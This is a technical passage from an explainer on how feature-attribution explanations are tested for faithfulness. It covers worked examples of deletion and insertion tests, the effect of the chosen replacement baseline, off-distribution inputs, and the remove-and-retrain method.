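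*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes these two ideas in models with terms from the philosophy of causation. A feature is a *but-for cause* if changing it alone changes the output. It is an *actual cause* if changing it would change the output under some setting of the other features. When both features of an OR are present, neither is a but-for cause, but both are actual causes, because changing either one would change the output if the other were absent. The first step of a deletion test can find only but-for causes.

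One example combines AND with OR. A model predicts "yes" if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features equal 1. Without x₁ the total falls to 0.2, so x₁ is necessary. It is not sufficient, because x₁ alone contributes 0.4. The total still reaches 0.5 without x₂ or without x₃, but not without both, so a "yes" requires x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

The smallest sets that preserve the prediction here are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, while the smallest set whose removal destroys it is {x₁}, so the two questions have different answers. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that earlier work on images already distinguished a smallest sufficient region from a smallest destroying region.

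Mothilal and colleagues also checked the top features from LIME and SHAP on real data. To test whether a feature was necessary, they changed only that feature and looked for values that flipped the prediction. To test whether it was sufficient, they held it fixed and changed everything else. On the income and credit datasets, two of their three benchmarks, changing features outside the top three flipped more predictions than changing any of the top three. More features lie outside the top three than in it, which weakens this as evidence against the rankings. Stronger evidence comes from a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped more predictions than changing its top-ranked one.

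Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities over a chosen set of inputs. A condition's *probability of sufficiency* is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the output. Its *probability of necessity* is the share of inputs getting the output that meet the condition. These are, respectively, the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the output from the condition.

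Suppose all four combinations of two features are equally likely. In the OR model, the presence of one feature has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3. In the AND model, its sufficiency is 1/2 and its necessity is 1. Both features of an OR have some necessity under this measure, unlike in a deletion test on one input, because the probabilities are calculated over a set of inputs that includes those with only one feature present.

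Researchers disagree about whether necessity or sufficiency matters more. Watson and colleagues expect most users to care mainly about sufficiency, while Mothilal and colleagues think a good explanation needs both. Results for the two can also vary separately. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked language models to rank the features behind their own answers and compared the rankings with measured effects. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the average correlation with necessity was almost the same on two tasks, at 0.571 and 0.573, but the correlation with sufficiency was 0.273 on one task and 0.698 on the other.

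### A case with no best ranking

In the two-feature examples, every ranking does equally well. With a third feature, the best ranking can differ between the two tests. Suppose a fire-alarm model reads two smoke detectors, x₁ and x₂, and a heat sensor, x₃. Its danger score is 3 if either smoke detector is on, plus 2 if the heat sensor is on. In the input being explained, all three are on, so the score is 5. In the reference input, all three are off, so the score is 0.

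The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, since the smoke detectors split their 3 points. The smoke detectors are interchangeable, which leaves only three rankings to compare:

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 2.83 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.17 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 3.50 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | 3.50 |
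| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 3.17 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 2.83 |

The best deletion ranking starts with the heat sensor, because switching off one smoke detector changes nothing while the other is on. The best insertion ranking starts with a smoke detector, which adds 3 points. The heat sensor comes next, because a second smoke detector would add nothing.

No ranking is best on both tests, and the best ranking for insertion is the worst for deletion. Random ordering averages 3.17 on each test. Although the Shapley values are exactly right, the ranking they give (x₃ first) is best on deletion but no better than random on insertion.

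The deletion test is useful for deciding which sensor to protect. Losing the heat sensor would be worst, because the smoke detectors are redundant with each other. The insertion test is useful for someone who can afford only one sensor, who should buy a smoke detector.

Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, an option in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, gives 0.33, 0 and −0.33 and so selects the Shapley ranking. This result depends on giving the two claims equal weight, and a different weighting could select another ranking. *Learn to Rank* (2026) defines attribution quality by deletion and insertion and trains an attribution method directly on them. For a model like this alarm, training cannot produce a ranking that is best on both tests, because none exists.

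Part of the difficulty is that a ranking cannot show that either smoke detector will do. Listing the smallest sets that keep the full score of 5, which are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, does show this. Watson and colleagues provide an algorithm that reports minimal sufficient sets instead of one number per feature.

### How interactions enter the area

Hama and colleagues derive a formula for how much each interaction contributes to the area under an insertion curve:

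AUC = Σᵤ (n − last(u) + 1) × Δᵤ

AUC is again the sum of the scores along the curve. The other terms are:

- **n** is the number of features.
- **u** runs over every subset of the features, including the empty set and single features.
- **Δᵤ** is the part of the score that appears only once every feature in u has been inserted. For a single feature, it is the change from inserting that feature first. For a pair, it is f(both) − f(one) − f(other) + f(neither), which is zero if the two effects simply add up. For the empty set, it is the starting score.
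- **last(u)** is the position in the ranking of the last member of u, or 0 for the empty set.
- **n − last(u) + 1** is therefore the number of points on the curve that include Δᵤ.

In the alarm model, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are 3 and Δ₃ is 2. The smoke detectors' interaction, Δ₁₂, is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, which cancels the points that would otherwise count twice. All the other terms are zero. For the ranking x₁, x₃, x₂, the formula gives:

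3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × (−3) = 13

This matches the sum of the curve, 0 + 3 + 5 + 5. If x₂ comes second instead of last, the penalty of −3 counts at two points instead of one, and the total falls to 11. A good insertion ranking therefore puts at least one member of a negative interaction late and all members of a positive interaction, such as an AND, early.

For highest-first deletion, Hama and colleagues' corresponding formula uses the first member of each subset:

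AUC′ = Σᵤ first(u) × Δᵤ

For the empty set, first(u) is n + 1. The change is needed because an interaction depends on all its members. Insertion completes the set only when the last member is added, whereas deletion breaks it as soon as the first is removed. For the ranking x₃, x₁, x₂, the formula gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 2 × (−3) = 11, which matches 5 + 3 + 3 + 0. A low deletion area requires negative interactions to last as long as possible, so both smoke detectors should come late, whereas for insertion only one of them should.

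The formula also makes it easy to construct cases in which ranking by Shapley value does not give the largest insertion area. Hama and colleagues use three features with Δ₁ = 3, Δ₂ = 2, Δ₃ = 1 and one interaction, Δ₁₂ = A. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between features 1 and 2, so the Shapley values are 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. As long as A is above −2, they rank the features 1, 2, 3. The areas for two of the possible rankings are:

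AUC(1, 2, 3) = 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2A = 14 + 2A

AUC(1, 3, 2) = 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + A = 13 + A

The second area is larger whenever A is below −1. So for any A between −2 and −1, the Shapley ranking is not the best one for insertion.

When A = −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so feature 2 ranks above feature 3. Once feature 1 has been inserted, however, feature 2 adds only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. The Shapley value assigns half of the negative interaction to feature 2, but inserting feature 2 after feature 1 incurs all of it. The Shapley ranking has an insertion area of 11, compared with 11.5 for the ranking 1, 3, 2, but it gives the best possible deletion area for this model, 8.5.

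Hama and colleagues regard this as a difference between two definitions, not a fault in either. No such case exists with only two features. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) raises a similar doubt about ranking features by probabilistic values, a family of averages that includes the Shapley value.

Ranking features by Shapley value maximises the insertion area if the model is a strictly increasing function of an additive model, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount to a total and the score always rises with that total. Logistic regression is an example, because it adds up the features' contributions and converts the total into a probability. The conversion creates interactions among the features on the probability scale, but it doesn't change which features contribute most.

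The proof swaps two neighbouring features in a ranking. The swap changes the curve only at the point where the test has inserted just one of the two. That point is higher if the feature with the larger contribution comes first. Repeating swaps until no improvement is possible puts the features in order of contribution, which is also their order by Shapley value. If the increasing function is smooth, integrated gradients give the same order.

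The same ranking is also best for deletion, because the features left after each step have the smallest possible total. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise finds that, for linear models, the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. For models like these, if one attribution scores better on deletion and another scores better on insertion, neither has the ideal ranking. The fire alarm is not such a model, because x₂ adds 3 points by itself but nothing once x₁ is present.

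### Whether one test is the right one

Since the tests can disagree even when each is working properly, it is natural to ask which of them really measures faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the question has no general answer. They begin by describing every test in the same form:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model score. A test consists of three choices. The *comparisons*, ω, determine the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The *assessment*, ℓ, is what the tester calculates from the original score and the score on each altered input. The *aggregation*, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number, where higher is better. The table lists these three choices for each of their eight examples. The prediction-gap tests add random noise to features instead of removing them.

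| Test | Altered input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a random perturbation | Minus the squared prediction error | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random set of features replaced | Fall in score, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Fall in score | Single value |
| AOPC | Input without the top features, at several cut-offs | Fall in score | Mean |
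| Prediction gap, important features | Input with noise in the top features | Size of the change in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Minus the fall in score | Single value |
| Insertion area | Reference with the top features restored | Score | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Input with noise in all but the top features | Minus the size of the change in score | Mean |

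Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and differ only in how many comparisons they make. The table also shows how each test uses the attribution. For infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the tester chooses the altered inputs without looking at the attribution, then uses its numbers in the assessment. For the other six, the attribution only determines which inputs to try.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of numbers or a highlighted passage can't be judged accurate until someone specifies what it claims. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted passage or that the passage is enough for the prediction. An attribution could be a set of predicted changes, a ranking, or a way of picking out the top few features. The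 explanation's purpose has to determine the claim, which they illustrate with the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other interpretations of the disagreement. One is that people hold rival theories of faithfulness, as they do of fairness or privacy. They reply that all eight tests share a standard of accuracy, because each checks a claim against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The tests differ only in which claim they check and where they check it.

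The tests' formulas define different quantities, so their results can disagree even without measurement error. In the four-feature proof, every score is exact, and the rankings still reverse. Researchers therefore cannot resolve the disagreement by measuring more accurately, as they could if the tests were imperfect measures of the same quantity.

The case against measurement error seems decisive for these tests. The case against rival theories is weaker, because the framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores. Someone might hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation actually uses the features the explanation names. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view, but their framework cannot represent a test of it, so the eight tests agree partly because of how they were chosen. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests of this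 kind, and it holds up well for those tests.

The reference that supplies the values of removed features is a borderline case. It can be part of the claim, as when a rejected applicant wants a comparison with someone who was approved. It can also be only a practical way to remove a feature, in which case one reference may work better than another.

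## What replaces a deleted feature

An image classifier that takes 50,176 pixels needs a value for every one of them. A tester who deletes a pixel therefore has to give it another value, so a deletion test on images always measures the effect of replacing pixel values. Text is a partial exception, because many text classifiers accept sentences of any length and a tester can leave a word out.

The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered all but one of its segments. The probability fell only to 77% when they filled each covered segment with its own average colour, but to 9% when they used black. The average colours left the edges between segments visible, which was apparently enough for the classifier to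 recognise the dog.

### One model, two references

The same problem arises in a model with two features and no interactions. Let the score be x₁ + 3x₂ and the input be (10, 2), which scores 16. Replacing feature i with a reference value rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight.

| Reference | Effect of feature 1 | Effect of feature 2 | Deletion area, feature 1 first | Deletion area, feature 2 first |
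|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 × (10 − 0) = 10 | 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 | 7 | 9 |
| (9, 0) | 1 × (10 − 9) = 1 | 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 | 13.75 | 11.25 |

A lower area is better, so feature 1 should rank first with the zero reference and feature 2 with the other reference. The correct ranking depends on the choice of reference.

Attribution for a linear model still needs a reference. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that taking each feature's contribution to be its weight times its value assumes a reference of zero. Methods that don't require the user to choose a reference can still have a hidden one, as input × gradient did with the rescaled collision data. Its reference is zero, which in standardised climate data means the long-term average climate, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes.

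### Black and average values

Zero is a good replacement when it means that nothing is there, as with the empty stockroom in the bicycle example. It is a bad one for blood sugar, an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so a model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous may predict an emergency. Conversely, if a patient's level really were zero, integrated gradients with a zero reference would give it no importance, because the input and the reference would be the same. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that all-zero references are often meaningless in medicine.

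In photographs, a pixel value of zero is usually black. Replacing the black parts of a killer whale with zeros changes nothing, so a deletion test scores them as irrelevant even if the classifier depends on them.

Black patches can also push a classifier towards particular classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and had largely lost any connection to the photograph once a quarter of it was covered. Jain and colleagues call this *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports a medical example, in which masking unimportant regions of a scan pushed predictions towards "healthy"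 while the tumour was still visible. On such a model, a deletion test of the tumour prediction could make almost any region look important.

Using another fill colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top features from any two colours agreed little more than random selections would.

A feature's average over a dataset can itself be informative, so it isn't always a neutral replacement. For example, a normal temperature is evidence against an infection, but replacing it with the average temperature leaves the prediction unchanged. Filling each segment with its own average colour has the further weakness that it hardly alters a nearly uniform segment, such as an out-of-focus background, as Sokol and Flach's dog example showed.

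A tester cannot judge by eye whether a fill is neutral, because its effect depends on the model. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. One had learned to ignore grey squares and still confidently predicted the right class when they covered much of the image. The same squares severely disrupted the other, which had not learned to ignore them.

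### Blur, noise and pixels from other images

Blurring removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours, so it works best when the classifier relies on detail. A smooth patch of sky looks much the same after blurring, so the test will underrate the patch even if the classifier uses its colour. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a blurred reference as biased towards high-frequency information, meaning places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

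Random noise does not favour edges in this way, but its neighbouring pixels are independent, unlike those in a photograph. A random value may also fall close to the original, so that the test barely changes that pixel. Averaging over many draws reduces this problem but requires more runs. The result still depends on the distribution from which the noise is drawn.

Replacing deleted pixels with pixels from another real photograph avoids artificial values. However, a patch of a duck photograph pasted into a dog photograph is evidence for "duck", so the classifier receives contradictory information. This rule caused a particularly steep fall in confidence compared with the others that Blücher and colleagues tried, although every pasted patch was realistic by itself. The rule also doesn't account for which pixels are likely given the rest of the image.

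### Inpainting and dropped patches

Inpainting uses the remaining pixels to fill the gap. Simple versions extend the surrounding colours, while diffusion models can generate convincing new content. In Blücher and colleagues' tests, diffusion inpainting preserved the original prediction best.

That may be because inpainting puts the deleted evidence back. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the surrounding winter scene. The classifier's score stays high, and the test gives the faithful attribution a poor result. In another of their examples, the test removed scattered pixels for one attribution and a structured region for another. The inpainting model restored the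 same content in both cases, so the deletion scores were identical.

Vision transformers let a tester remove part of an image without putting anything in its place. These models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. *Attention*, which passes information between tokens, works with any number of them, so a tester can drop the tokens for a region or block attention to them throughout the network. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of an image this way, and that when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that vision transformers classified correctly with tokens dropped but ResNet-50 misclassified with the same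 regions masked.

Dropping tokens also made deletion tests more informative. On ResNet-50 with masked pixels, LIME's explanations changed the predictions about as quickly as random explanations, but on the transformer with dropped tokens, LIME's changed them clearly faster.

Removing tokens works only for models that accept a variable number of them. It also removes whole patches, which were 16 × 16 pixels in Jain and colleagues' main experiment, so a tester cannot use it to delete only a thin line that crosses a patch. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so a model could in principle still recognize a deleted dog from the shape of the gap.

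### Why matching the test's rule helps

Many attribution methods have their own replacement rule, and they tend to do better when the test uses the same one. For a linear model, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the fall in score that a deletion test records if it uses the same reference. In the linear example, integrated gradients calculated from (0, 0) rank feature 1 first. If the test used (9, 0) instead, they would do worse than the plain gradient, which ranks feature 2 first.

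Covert and colleagues saw this effect with handwritten digits. Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of it on 1,000 photographs, where integrated gradients with a blurred reference did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels. Blücher and colleagues measured it more systematically. They calculated Shapley values with each of four replacement rules, then tested each set of values with all four rules. The table shows, in thousandths, how much larger the deletion area was than when the two rules matched. Positive numbers are worse.

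| Rule used for the Shapley values | Test: average colour | Test: another photograph | Test: colour from the same photograph | Test: simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Another photograph | 1.4 | 0 | 5.2 | −0.7 |
| Colour from the same photograph | 1.4 | 11.2 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Simple inpainting | 11.4 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 0 |

The matching rule scored best in three of the four tests and almost tied in the other. These gaps are small, but so are many of the differences that benchmarks report. In a separate deletion test with diffusion inpainting, the best Shapley values scored only 0.01 better than layer-wise relevance propagation.

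### Eleven rules on the same classifier

Picard and colleagues tested many more rules. They ran deletion and insertion tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deletion comparison covered more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. Their 11 replacement rules were:

- five fills with a single colour (black, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median and the image's own mean)
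- two kinds of random noise
- two ways of shuffling pixels, across the whole image or within a small area
- two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up.

On the ResNet, the deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially with the rule for replacing deleted features. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, which Picard and colleagues tested with nine rules. Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet and somewhat less so on the transformer.

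Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion is misleading. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images close to it. The deletion result makes sense because the score is highest at the start, when the photograph is nearly intact. Methods do best on an insertion test when their first few pixels make the image recognisable to the classifier again. The same methods may do this best under every rule, but it is a narrower task than identifying what the classifier used in the original photograph.

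They also prove that the best method can depend on the replacement rule even for a linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and the features with the largest contributions should go first, as in any additive model. Input × gradient, integrated gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE all produce this order.

If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the expected change in the score is wᵢ times the average noise, whatever the feature's original value. The best order then depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient equals. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is optimal for deletion, but their proof has a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1 and raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so changing the features with the largest weights first raises the score fastest and is the worst order for deletion.

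The plain gradient is optimal if the noise lowers the features on average. In the two-feature example, noise averaging −0.5 gives expected scores of 16, 14.5 and 14 with feature 2 first, and 16, 15.5 and 14 with feature 1 first. The gradient ranks feature 2 first, which is the better order here, although the opposite order was better with the zero reference. If the noise averages zero, the expected score doesn't change and all rankings tie. The broader conclusion still holds despite the error, because the best ranking depends on weight times value under zero replacement and on weight alone under added noise.

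### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues want a replacement rule to remove the information in a region, which they measure by how far the classifier's outputs fall, while keeping the image similar to the training data. None of the existing rules they tested did both well. The rules that removed more information also produced images less similar to the training data. Many also failed to give the classifier a neutral input, since the ResNet confidently assigned a class to several images made entirely of replacement values.

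Picard and colleagues propose making a separate blank image for each classifier. They optimise an image until the activations that feed the classifier's last layer are as close to zero as possible, then use its pixels as replacements. The blank images look very different for different classifiers. This rule achieved a better balance than the others, though part of the advantage may follow from its construction. They note that zero activations limit the blank image's distance from the training data, and they measure realism by that distance. Limiting the blank's distance doesn't guarantee that an image made of half a photograph and half a blank will also be close to the training data.

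Blücher and colleagues also wanted reliable replacements, but judged reliability differently. They replaced patches in random order and calculated the area under the curve of the original class's probability. They treated a high area as a good sign because it meant the classifier was still using the remaining patches. By that standard, diffusion inpainting is excellent. But a high area can also mean that the replacement removed very little information, as with the Eskimo dog at 77%, and the random-order curve cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

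### Combining both deletion orders

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the replacement rule. They built 40 test set-ups from five replacement rules, four patch sizes and two classifiers, and used each to rank several standard attribution methods on 100 photographs. Deleting the highest-rated patches first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and deleting the lowest-rated first, the reverse of insertion, produced 23.

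Their remedy, the *symmetric relevance gain* (SRG), is the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area. This is the insertion-minus-deletion score from the fire-alarm example.

A random ordering has the same expected area, R, in the highest-first and lowest-first tests. If the score is a probability, the highest-first area can be at most R below random, and the lowest-first area at most 1 − R above it. Under a harsh replacement rule with R = 0.2, a good attribution can therefore differ from random by at most 0.2 in the highest-first test and 0.8 in the lowest-first test. A mild rule with R = 0.8 reverses these limits. The difference between the two areas has a theoretical maximum of 1 under any rule, because R cancels out.

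SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across the 40 set-ups was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for highest-first deletion and 0.0128 for lowest-first deletion.

SRG still favours attribution methods that use the same replacement rule as the test. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same rule and 0.40 with average colours. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, so Shapley values scored highest even with the mismatched rule. Blücher and colleagues were surprised that plain gradients scored slightly better than integrated gradients, 0.25 to 0.23. But they calculated integrated gradients only with a zero reference, and a mismatch could explain a gap that small.

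Picard and colleagues then tried SRG with ten replacement rules and 12 attribution methods, and found it as unstable as deletion or insertion alone. They suggest that the results differ because none of Blücher and colleagues' rules removed a lot of information. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Picard and colleagues tested more attribution methods, which gives rankings more opportunities to change. Their definitions also use logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. Logits have no fixed maximum, so the argument about the available room no longer applies. SRG therefore looks useful for a limited family of rules, but the choice of rule may still matter.

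The choice of replacement also gives researchers room to favour their own methods. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) reports deletion tests on handwritten digits. When random noise replaced the deleted pixels, the plain gradient ranked first and layer-wise relevance propagation last, but layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first when the pixels were blurred instead. On PneumoniaMNIST, a medical image dataset, the researchers could make any of three methods rank first by changing the replacement rule, the number of pixels per step and whether they rescaled the attributions. All of these settings are common in published work.

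Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a test that gives a convenient result, although someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Averaging also treats the choice of replacement as a technical detail, which it often is not.

### When the reference is part of the question

People often ask why a model made one prediction rather than another. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated climates to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, ignoring natural year-to-year variation. For one simulated map of 2022, it estimated 15.4°C. They explained this estimate using four reference maps:

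| Reference map | Network's estimate for it | Difference to explain | Regions that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

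The zero map shows why the Earth is not at freezing point, which is mostly because the tropics and subtropics are warm. The 1850–1880 map shows what has warmed since the nineteenth century, and the Himalayas matter a lot in it, although they hardly matter in the comparison with zero. Integrated gradients and a fast approximation of Shapley values gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference.

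Averaging the four explanations would produce attributions that add up to about 3.5°C, the difference between 2022 and a world at about 12°C. That isn't the difference anyone wanted explained. If the question is about warming since the nineteenth century, the test should replace regions of the 2022 map with their 1850–1880 values, and every method being compared should use that same reference.

An attribution method has an advantage when it uses the same replacement rule as the test. If the goal is to explain the model's output relative to a particular reference, that advantage is fair, because a method with a different reference measures something else and should score lower. If the reference is only a way to hide pixels, the advantage is a bias in the test.

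Mamalakis and colleagues think the problem mainly affects regression. They argue that in classification the classes already supply the contrast, so a single reference with no information in it should be enough. Hama and colleagues describe a case that suggests otherwise. Altering a few carefully chosen pixels in a photograph can sometimes change a classifier's output. A deletion test that uses the altered photograph as its reference would then show that the original classification depended on only those pixels. An insertion test that starts from a blurred copy might show that it depended on many. Both results are correct, because the first concerns the difference between two nearly identical photographs and the second concerns what it takes to recognise the object.

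If someone only wants to know which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on, the question does not determine what should replace the deleted pixels. A ranking that holds only when those pixels are black may reflect the classifier's reaction to black more than the photograph. In this case, it is reasonable to test several replacement rules and average the ranks, as long as each rule removes information the classifier could use.

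## Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A replacement that removes a lot of information usually also produces an *off-distribution input*, one unlike the model's training data. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a tester greys out the dog's face. The score may have fallen because the classifier relied on the face, or because the grey patch made the input unfamiliar. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

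Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50s trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 13 points of the 76-point fall came from lost information that retraining could not make up for, and the other 63 came from the original model's unfamiliarity with such images.

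Comparing an attribution with a random ordering removes some of this effect, but only if both orderings produce images that are equally unfamiliar to the classifier. A solid grey region may be more or less unfamiliar to it than thousands of scattered grey dots.

### A fixed model's response is still a fact

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, set out a simple reply to this objection before arguing that it is not enough. The reply is that, with a single trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the prediction to fall. Asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

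The reply works if the goal is to explain how the model responds to that particular replacement. For example, a factory may want to know what its inspection system does when part of the camera image goes black. Black pixels are then the case of interest, so it doesn't matter that the system never trained on them.

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs doesn't work if the goal is to identify the evidence the model has learned to use. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on other factors, such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings, which together act as a kind of prior. Hase and colleagues call attributions based on these outputs *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey different information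 from what people expect.

Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To delete a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that never appeared in the dictionary. Every deletion therefore compares the word's score with the mask token's score, which the training data did not determine. Suppose two training runs both produce models that score "pleasant" at 0.9 for positive sentiment, but the first model scores the mask token at 0.3 and the second scores it at 0.8. The importance of "pleasant" is then 0.6 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

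This seems right for the mask token. The argument is weaker early in a deletion curve, where the input still resembles the training data.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), makes the altered inputs familiar:

1. Calculate attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-rated 10% of pixels with the average colour.
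3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Removing the inputs that a good attribution method ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) all seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than random ordering on every collection. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both calculate attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, then take the average square or the variance, respectively.

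### Retraining changes the target

Suppose x₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the label is positive when x₁ is 1. The original model uses only x₁. Replacing a feature with zero removes its information about the label, so the accuracy of a model that uses only that feature falls to 50%.

| Attribution's top feature | Accuracy of the original model without it | Accuracy after retraining without it |
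|---|---|---|
| x₁ (correct for this model) | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ (wrong for this model) | 100% | 100% |

When x₁ and x₂ are copies of each other and the original model depends on x₁, the deletion test identifies the correct attribution. ROAR gives the correct and incorrect attributions the same result, because a model retrained without one copy can learn to use the other. The retrained accuracy shows that x₁ adds nothing to x₂ in the data, but not that the original model cannot work without x₁.

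ROAR can also score one attribution above another for reasons unrelated to the original model. If we add a third feature, x₃, that is pure noise, the original model uses neither x₂ nor x₃, so there is no reason to rank one above the other. But removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing x₁ and x₃ doesn't lower it at all.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions, and that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling when informative inputs are removed. They argue that if accuracy does fall after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

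Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same difficulty. They generated 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while accuracy under ROAR did not fall until the informative features began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

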